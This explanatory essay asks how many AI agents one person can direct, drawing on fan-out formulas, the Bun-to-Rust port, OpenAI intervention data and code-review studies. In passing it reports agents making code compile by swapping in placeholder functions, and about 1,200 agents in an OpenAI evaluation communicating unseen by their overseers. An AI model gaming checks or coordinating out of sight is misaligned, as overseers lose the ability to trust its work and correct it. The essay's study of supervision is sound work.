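### What directing an agent involves

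Specifying a task can take one sentence or most of a day. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) describes a procurement agent that handles a whole purchase. The person responsible has to set targets for cost, quality and risk, and decide which exceptions the agent must refer to a human. Someone who only wants a meeting summary can skip nearly all of that.

Agents ask questions where the specification leaves gaps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

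However, the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how much attention it needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. In the model, an agent can keep working after it asks a question and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. This option makes it worthwhile to ask more often, yet lowers the model's total cost.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Digital Watch reports that experienced users tend to let the agent work without approving each action, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. They are still supervising the agent, so fewer approvals don't necessarily free much of their time.

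Checking can be the hardest part. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the record of an agent's work is long, dense and quickly produced, and that parts of it can change or disappear before anyone reads them. People may also check less carefully than they think. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which people caught 18% fewer errors when told the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot.

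### Three kinds of agent work

Bespoke work produces something new for a particular request, as unit production does. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers send one order to several addresses. Somebody has to decide whether to charge delivery for each parcel and what to refund if only one goes missing. The shop's owner may not have thought about either question until an agent asks, and the agent may choose an answer without asking. The feature has no earlier version to compare it with, so a person has to try it and judge whether customers will understand it.

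Repeated work applies the same kind of change many times, for example across thousands of files. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used agents to translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into Rust. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Nothing compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours.

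Sumner spent most of the project's 11 days monitoring the agents' workflows. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says he read the output for problems and then had the model edit the loop that was producing them. His job was closer to that of the engineers who lay out an assembly line than to that of the foreman who keeps it running. Sumner is an interested party, since he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

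Continuous work has no planned end. A standing agent handles events, such as customers' refund requests, as they arrive. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a service of this kind. In the model, an AI assistant resolves some requests and the rest wait in queues for a human, who can serve only one queue at a time.

The human's workload can then change quickly. Suppose a refund agent receives 400 requests a day and refers 5% of them to a person, who spends six minutes on each, or two hours in total. If a fault at the payment company raises the share to 40%, the person has 16 hours of work from a single day's requests.

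### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that one person can direct more agents on repeated work than on bespoke work if the person, the AI model, the tools and the required quality are the same. The hypothesis concerns the maximum span, so a person who runs only three agents on a repeated job because three are enough would not refute it.

The reasoning is the same as for the assembly line. In repeated work, one specification covers every item, and an answer to a question about one item often applies to the rest. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) makes a similar argument about hiring, proposing that firms find standardized tasks easier to specify, delegate to AI and assess, and that they consider human oversight more important when tasks are complex.

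Repetition alone does not let one person direct more agents, because repeated tasks also tend to be short. Suppose an agent on bespoke work finishes one task an hour and needs 15 minutes of a person's time for it. One person can then direct four agents. An agent on repeated work might finish a file every six minutes. If the person spends two minutes reading each file, they can direct only three agents. If tests are good enough that the person needs to read only one file in twenty, the average falls to six seconds per file, and they can direct 60. The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on whether repetition reduces the time a person must spend checking each agent's work.

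If AI agents followed the factory pattern, supervisors of continuous work would have the narrowest spans, since Woodward's process supervisors averaged only 13 workers. This is the least secure prediction, because the best supported explanation for those narrow spans is that the plants had few operators to supervise, not that supervisors couldn't handle more. Similarly, if a company has only one refund agent, its supervisor has a span of one, even if that person could manage fifty.

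Costly errors and hard exceptions, two other possible explanations for the narrow spans, could also apply to agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that the time available to intervene is one of the most consistent predictors of how well people take over from an automated system, and often matters more than experience. A supervisor may have only seconds to intervene when an agent controls equipment, but can usually wait until morning when it sorts email. Continuous work may therefore have no typical span.

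Standing agents run around the clock, so their supervisors have to work in shifts. A week has 168 hours, so constant cover takes at least five people who work 40 hours each. If ten standing agents need one supervisor on duty at all times, a company that employs five supervisors has two agents per supervisor on its payroll, but the supervisor on duty oversees all ten.

### Tests and fixed methods

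A factory's fixed methods specified how workers did the job, whereas an automated test usually checks only the result, which is closer to what Mintzberg calls standardization of outputs. Either can save a supervisor's time. Bun's large set of existing tests was written in a different language from the code the agents were replacing, so Sumner could run the same tests on the new version.

Writing new tests saves time only if enough work uses them. If it takes 20 hours to write tests that save two minutes of reading per file, the time is recovered after 600 files. The tests are easily worthwhile for a change to thousands of files, but seldom for one new feature. Unit producers had the same reason not to commission a work study for an order of three parts.

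Some repeated work is hard to test. An agent can rewrite 5,000 product descriptions to make them more appealing, but no simple test shows whether it succeeded. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research that found human oversight is hardest to scale when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. For work like this, the advantage of repetition could be small.

A person can also run more agents than they can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while human verification remains expensive, which gives firms a reason to use unverified output. Observed spans would then exceed maximum spans.

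### Copies of one model

Forty workers on an assembly line have different weaknesses, so a mistake by one is unlikely to appear in everyone's work. Agents that run on the same model, however, are likely to make many of the same errors. If the model misunderstands an unusual piece of code, it may mistranslate that piece wherever it occurs.

This can help the supervisor as well as hurt. One correction to the instructions can fix a fault in every agent's work at once, which no foreman could do for forty workers. But it also makes agents less useful for checking each other. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same faults, both will still miss 10%. Each change in the Bun project went through two reviews, and their value depended partly on how different their errors were.

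Agents also lack several human traits that affected spans in factories. They don't form cliques in large groups, and a firm can stop half of them mid-job without lowering the morale of the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that management structures rest on human constraints that agents may not share, and leaves open whether managing agents like workers is the best approach. Some agents may also be more obedient than others. According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), earlier research on organizing software agents did not have to consider this difference.

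Morale and crew size may have little effect on how many agents one person can direct, but the human supervisor's fatigue and divided attention still matter.

### Who counts as a subordinate

At one stage of the Bun project, Sumner had four workflows with 16 agents each. His span could be four or 64, depending on whether we count the workflows or the agents in them. Chargehands pose the same problem, but agents make it worse because adding another level takes little effort.

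*OrchVis* (2025) proposes a system in which one agent supervises the others and summarizes their work for a person. It argues that the effort of directly coordinating groups of agents grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) tests a similar division of labour in programming, where an expensive model plans and reviews the work of a cheap one.

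Each added level of agents multiplies the total number. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses this relationship to model organizations in which humans or AI can fill any position. A large total does not show that the span is wide, since a person who directs five agents, each of which directs ten more, is responsible for 55 agents but has a span of five.

Supervision by agents also has to be good enough to replace the person's. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that a monitoring agent faces the same risks as the agents it monitors, and that finding a problem does not prevent it. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people may be unable to see how agents organize their work unless the system records it.

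Agents may also communicate when people assume they are working separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents did so in an OpenAI evaluation that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated. If agents can influence each other, a supervisor who checks a few of them may miss what the group is doing.

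Some tasks require agents to depend on each other. The organization theorist James Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence, and *Harder Than the Task* (2026) applies his distinction to AI. In pooled work, people contribute separately to a common result. In sequential work, one person's output is the next person's input, and in reciprocal work the output goes back and forth. Changing thousands of files is mostly pooled work, although files that agents translate separately still have to fit together, as Bun's compiler errors show. Designing a feature is more often reciprocal.

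The number of agents on a bespoke task could stay low even if the supervisor has time for more. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) cites experiments in which central coordination helped groups of agents with parallel work, but using several agents sharply reduced performance on sequential reasoning. A developer with three agents on one feature may have no use for a fourth, just as a refinery may have no use for a seventh operator.

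### Ide and Talamàs's model

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to the kind of hierarchy that Garicano described. The AI agents all have the same knowledge and can be workers or "solvers", who help the workers. Garicano's formula determines how many workers a solver can help.

How people's work changes depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the people who previously did routine work, it takes over that work, and some of those people become solvers. The most knowledgeable solvers then help AI agents instead of human workers. If the AI knows as much as the former solvers, some of them return to routine work.

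Replacing human workers with AI agents can narrow or widen a solver's span, depending on what share of problems the agents can solve. In the example that Ide and Talamàs use for their charts, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each request for help takes half as long as a job. The most knowledgeable solver starts with about 8.5 human workers, who can each solve 76% of their problems. The same solver can help only 3.5 agents if they can solve 42.5% of their problems, but about 13 if they can solve 85%.

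In the model, AI has the same level of knowledge for all work. If that level varies with the kind of work, the model supports the hypothesis. The span would be about 13 for agents that could solve 85% of the problems in bespoke work, and about 40 for agents that could solve 95% of those in repeated work. But the model covers only one of the supervisor's four tasks, answering questions. Its agents never mistake a wrong answer for a right one, so nobody has to check their work.

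It also implies that no firm would use AI agents as both workers and solvers, because the solvers would know nothing that the workers didn't. In practice, firms may still have agents direct other agents, since a supervising agent can divide up or summarize the work without knowing more than the agents it directs. The supervising agent may also run on a better model.

### Checking and consequential decisions

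In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) extend a similar model to include AI that sometimes gives wrong answers that look right. Only people who know the subject can detect these errors. They find that as AI improves, the span of control first narrows and then widens. They find this whether the AI does the work itself or assists people, and whether workers or experts use it.

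When AI does the workers' tasks, the span narrows at first because firms need fewer workers but about as many experts. This resembles the process plants, where machines had replaced most of the operators. Later, the remaining workers know more and refer fewer problems upward, so each expert can support more of them. But Xu and colleagues count only people. If an expert's team shrinks from 20 people to ten and each person directs five agents, the expert's span halves by their count, even though the team now includes 50 agents.

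*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a limit on how wide spans can grow. AI reduces the time a manager spends on each subordinate, but some consequential decisions still need a person. If those decisions take a share *f* of the manager's time for each subordinate, the span cannot exceed 1/*f*. In one illustration, each subordinate initially takes 30% of the manager's time, which allows a span of about three. If AI can cut that to no less than 6%, the span can approach but not exceed about 17.

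A decision does not create this limit if it takes the same time however many subordinates there are. This suggests another reason to expect wider spans in repeated work. Sumner could decide once, for all his agents, how the translation should work, but someone who directs agents on ten different features has ten sets of decisions to make.

Farach also excludes decisions that people can easily avoid by trying the alternatives. The owner of the online shop could have agents build three versions of the new checkout page and test them all, instead of choosing one in advance. This would make bespoke work easier to supervise, although someone would still have to compare the versions. Farach developed his model for managers of people, and he assumed its limits rather than measuring them. He notes that applying it to AI agents would require testing separately whether each additional agent takes up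 the same amount of attention.

### Contingency theory applied to agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies span of control to AI agents, considering how many an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. According to the paper, the number depends on the goal, the field of work, and how much reliability matters compared with cost. A company might accept a few clumsy product descriptions but no payroll mistakes, and so assign fewer agents to each payroll supervisor even though both jobs are repeated work.

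*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* turns contingency theory into rules for software. The more uncertain a task is, the more evidence the system collects and the more thoroughly it reviews the work. Permanent rules stay the same across tasks, but the system chooses temporary agents and how to arrange them for each task.

Woodward could sensibly give each firm an average span because a factory's foremen and departments stayed in place from one order to the next. Someone who directs agents can reorganize much faster, and might have fifty working on a repeated change in the morning and three on a new feature in the afternoon. An average for that person or their company would describe neither job well, so a fair test of the hypothesis has to record the number of agents separately for each task.

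## Evidence on how many agents one person can direct

Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have been measuring fan-out, the number of robots or agents one operator can keep usefully at work at once. At least one of their experiments made the task easier while keeping the robots and controls the same. Evidence on AI agents is newer, and most of it shows how many agents ran or how much they produced, which can differ greatly from how many a person directed or checked.

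### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long the robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. The interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The two give the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's attention. While one agent works, the person has time for two others, so the fan-out is 20 / 10 + 1 = 3. If each agent can work alone for an hour and needs only two minutes of attention, the person has time for 30 others, and the fan-out is 60 / 2 + 1 = 31. Most of the difference comes from the shorter interactions. If each agent worked alone for an hour but still needed 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out would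 be only 7.

Garicano's formula, like the previous one, depends on the share of a person's time that each subordinate takes. An agent that needs 10 minutes of a person's time in every 30 takes a third of it, so the person can direct three such agents.

The three agents in the first example may not all be working at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, contrast a car, which keeps moving while the driver steers, with a factory robot, which stands still while someone sets it up. If agents stop whenever they need attention, only two of the three are working at any time. Olsen and Wood count only active robots, so their version of the formula divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time, without the "+ 1".

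### An experiment with easier and harder mazes

Olsen and Wood tested their formula in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. They gave each participant 18 robots, far more than they expected anyone to use, and measured fan-out as the average number in motion. Some early participants made little effort, and videotapes showed that they could easily have run more robots, so their observed spans were below their maximum. The researchers then switched to races between eight people for cash prizes.

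The robots came in three types. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and kept trying to get closer to its goal, and the third planned a route around the obstacles it could sense. In one version of the race, the researchers made the display smaller so that participants had to scroll to see the whole maze.

| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
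|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

With fewer obstacles, fan-out rose by 78% for the robots that planned a route, 26% for the simplest robots and 14% for those that bounced. The easier maze helped most when the robots could use the open space.

This experiment comes close to testing whether the kind of work affects how many subordinates one person can direct, because the robots, the controls and the number of targets stayed the same. However, the obstacles changed only how often a robot got stuck, which resembles Perrow's task variability. Every race was still a search of a maze, so the experiment did not compare bespoke with repeated work.

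A higher fan-out also doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner. But the number of moving robots multiplied by their speed setting barely changed, from 7.6 to 8.0. A faster AI model could likewise reduce the number of agents a person can direct without reducing the agents' total output.

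Interaction time also seems to depend on how many robots a person directs. Besides solving a robot's problem and giving it a command, the operator has to notice which robot needs help and remember what it was doing. Olsen and Wood expected both to take longer with more robots, and remembering to take longer when the robots were in more varied situations. Their data fit the first expectation. They estimated that each bouncing robot needed nearly 40% more attention when participants kept 4.4 robots moving than when they kept 1.6 moving, although the robots' speed also differed.

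The second expectation also suggests that bespoke work limits how many agents one person can direct. A person directing ten agents on ten features has to recall a different problem each time they switch between agents, while someone whose agents are translating files can keep the same rules in mind.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Operators saw dead ends coming and intervened early, or set short goals because they didn't trust the robot. For the same reason, the length of task an AI agent can finish unaided is probably a poor guide to its neglect time.

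### Waiting for the operator

The simple formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft. The participants, most of whom had flown aircraft, had to keep the missions on schedule and change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each did one half-hour session with seven such events and another with 13.

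Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and unnoticed problems caused 264 seconds. Both kinds of delay were significantly longer in the sessions with more unexpected events. In those sessions, including the delays in the formula lowered by 36% to 67% the number of aircraft it predicted one person could control.

The size of the drop depended on the operator's software. It was smallest, at 36%, when the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested how to avoid them. People who used it spent so much effort improving the schedule that they missed aircraft in trouble, and in the busier sessions they could not effectively control even four aircraft. A dashboard for AI agents could have the same effect if it draws the supervisor's attention to the wrong problems.

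Only three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few. Each person supervised four aircraft, so the experiment could not show how performance changes with the number of aircraft.

The correction matters most when interactions are short. If agents wait an average of 10 minutes in both earlier examples, the fan-out of 3 falls to 20 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 2, and the fan-out of 31 falls to 60 / (2 + 10) + 1 = 6. Repeated work could lose most of its advantage if the supervisor is slow to notice problems.

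That may be too pessimistic for software. With six agents, the person in the second example would be busy for only 12 minutes in every 72. The formula gives such a low fan-out because a waiting aircraft may miss its target or fly into danger. An agent that waits to translate a file usually loses only time, so a company might run many more than six and accept the delays.

The uncorrected formula also overestimates fan-out because it assumes the operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce a fan-out of 31 to about 21, and a fan-out of 3 to 2.

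### From one robot to many

In earlier simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell, one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work that put the number of robots per operator at eight to 12. The vehicles, tasks and degrees of autonomy differed, so these figures do not establish a general human limit.

Some fan-out figures are calculated, not observed in people running that many robots. *Plan or not* (2014) measured how much of a person's time a search-and-rescue robot took up, and from this calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to help choose its test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. In its pilot studies, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds. If every interaction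 took that long, the fan-out would be about 7.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) shows how much fan-out can vary between tasks. One robot system worked for 2,472 seconds on a task with a disk and needed 21 seconds of an operator's attention. On a task with a test tube, it worked for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of attention. Dividing working time by attention time gives a fan-out of about 118 for the disk task and 33 for the test tube task. Ten robots would take up 8.5% of one operator's time on the disk task and 30.8% on the test tube task.

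These estimates come from a single robot, and averages don't show how often two robots would need help at once. Still, the figures differ more than threefold between two tasks that a robot does repeatedly. A fair comparison of bespoke and repeated work would need several tasks of each kind. Otherwise, the result could depend mostly on which tasks the researchers chose.

The formula also assumes that the operator deals with one robot at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an online study of people steering large swarms of simple robots, found that some tasks had no limit beyond which extra robots stopped helping. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) criticizes existing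 fan-out models for making this assumption. He also considers them too optimistic, because their variables mix what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

### Agents running and agents directed

In April 2025 Microsoft proposed that companies consider their "human-agent ratio". This ratio does not measure how many agents one person can direct. A company with 100 employees and 500 agents has five agents per employee, but if only ten employees direct the agents, their average span is 50. The ratio also does not measure how carefully anyone checks the agents' work.

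OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar ratio for the company's own research organization. Until June 2026, the organization's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, which could be one agent running around the clock, three running during office hours, or 25 running for an hour each.

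Researchers' use varies widely around the average. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI also reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. That count is each person's peak for the day and includes agents started by other agents, so it can be much higher than the number a researcher directs personally.

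### The Bun port

The translation of Bun into Rust is the best documented case here of one person directing many agents on repeated work. Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days but never ran more than four at once, with about 64 agents in all.

While fixing compiler errors, the 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent made a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the reviewers' corrections, so half of the agents only reviewed the work of others. About 1,600 separate changes fixed the roughly 16,000 errors the compiler had reported.

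Sumner couldn't have checked everything himself. In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 changes, which would have left him about five seconds for each. The finished port added just over a million lines, and he would have had to read more than 9,000 an hour to get through them in 11 ten-hour days. Instead, he read samples of the output and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, while tests did most of the remaining checking. On Linux alone the test suite made nearly 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the new version pass.

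He did a lot of his work before the agents started translating in bulk. He spent about three hours with the model on a guide to the translation, had agents analyze how the program used memory, and tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began to undo one another's work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, some agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with placeholders. One edit to the instructions stopped this within a few hours.

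Corrections like these help explain how one person could direct so many agents, because the agents shared their instructions. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun, so he probably recognized mistakes faster than most engineers would.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction that ran in every version of the old program was missing from the release version of the new one. The fault was easy to miss because the version that developers use for testing worked.

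Bun also provides a small example of continuous work. After the port, the team set up software that feeds unusual input to parts of the program day and night. It passes any bugs it finds to an agent, which proposes a fix for people to review. By early July, less than two months after the port, the agent had proposed about 15 fixes. Reviewing those would take very little time each week, so the people responsible could probably supervise several such systems.

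### Interventions in longer research tasks

OpenAI's data cover work that is less routine, including experiments, troubleshooting and research code. Between January and July 2026, over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. This fits the hypothesis that one person can direct fewer agents on bespoke work, but task length could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose each hour of work has a 10% chance of needing an intervention. A one-hour task then needs help 10% of the time and an eight-hour task 57% of the time, even though the hourly rate is the same.

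The number of interventions also doesn't measure how long they took. Suppose an agent works for two hours on a task and needs one intervention. If the intervention takes five minutes, the fan-out is 120 / 5 + 1 = 25. If the researcher has to spend an hour finding out what went wrong, the fan-out is 120 / 60 + 1 = 3. Neither figure includes the time to specify the task or check the result.

The figure of over half leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have failed because nobody intervened. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. It also measured its own products and describes its methods as preliminary. The data are good evidence that researchers could not leave most long tasks alone, but they don't show how many agents one person can direct.

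### Review as the limit on output

Even if agents need little help while they work, somebody may have to check what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

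The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5.

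The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Careful review declined further, with the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented falling from about 39% to 21%. About half were approved without comment throughout. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that no human reviewed therefore rose from about 11 to 99, while the number that received comments rose only from 39 to 65.

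The number of commented reviews grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. A study by He and colleagues found that the median reviewer still made only about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much work people check carefully, although reviewers may also have decided that many changes didn't need comments.

They may have been right about that. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But these measures can miss serious faults, and code that nobody understands may become expensive to maintain only years later.

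Review rates are low outside this company too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its open-source sample, 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30% among contributors it classes as "fleet operators". That share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't fully explain the low rate.

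He and colleagues did not count how many agents each developer ran, so their results do not give a span of control. The results do show why a count of running agents can mislead. A developer might have ten agents finish ten changes in a morning. If colleagues can carefully review only four that day, the other six have to wait or go ahead with less scrutiny.

### Comparing task types directly

None of these studies of AI agents varies the type of task while holding the model, the tools and the method of checking constant. Sumner's 64 agents and the interventions at OpenAI fit the hypothesis, but the two cases also differ in the people, the models, the quality of the tests and what each source measured. Any of these differences could explain why one person ran dozens of agents in one case and researchers often had to intervene in the other.

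He and colleagues come somewhat closer because they compare different kinds of work within one company. By April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Maintenance, which includes routine jobs such as updating software components, grew only as much as pull requests overall. If AI's main advantage were in repeated work, we might expect maintenance to have grown most.

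This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The company may not have needed much more maintenance, just as extra robots don't help when others have nearly finished searching a maze. The classification relies on the titles of pull requests, which AI tools word more uniformly than people do. The study also measures output, which a developer could double with one very fast agent.

An experiment could have the same developers build new features on some days and make one kind of change across many files on others, using the same model and tools. The researchers would vary the number of agents from one to perhaps 32 and measure how much work passed the same final inspection. The maximum span would be the number of agents beyond which adding more no longer increased that amount.

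Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many sessions for each number of agents. Olsen and Wood avoided a similar expense by giving participants more robots than they could use and counting how many stayed active. That shortcut is riskier with AI agents. A stopped robot obviously needs help, but a count of active agents could include some that have spent hours on work somebody will have to throw away.

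Checking would also be hard to hold constant, because good automated tests are one of the main reasons to expect an advantage for repeated work. The researchers could run the experiment once with tests and once with people reading every change. If developers could direct more agents on repeated work even without tests, repetition itself would be part of the reason. If the advantage appeared only with tests, the quality of a company's tests would predict its maximum span better than whether its work is bespoke or repeated.
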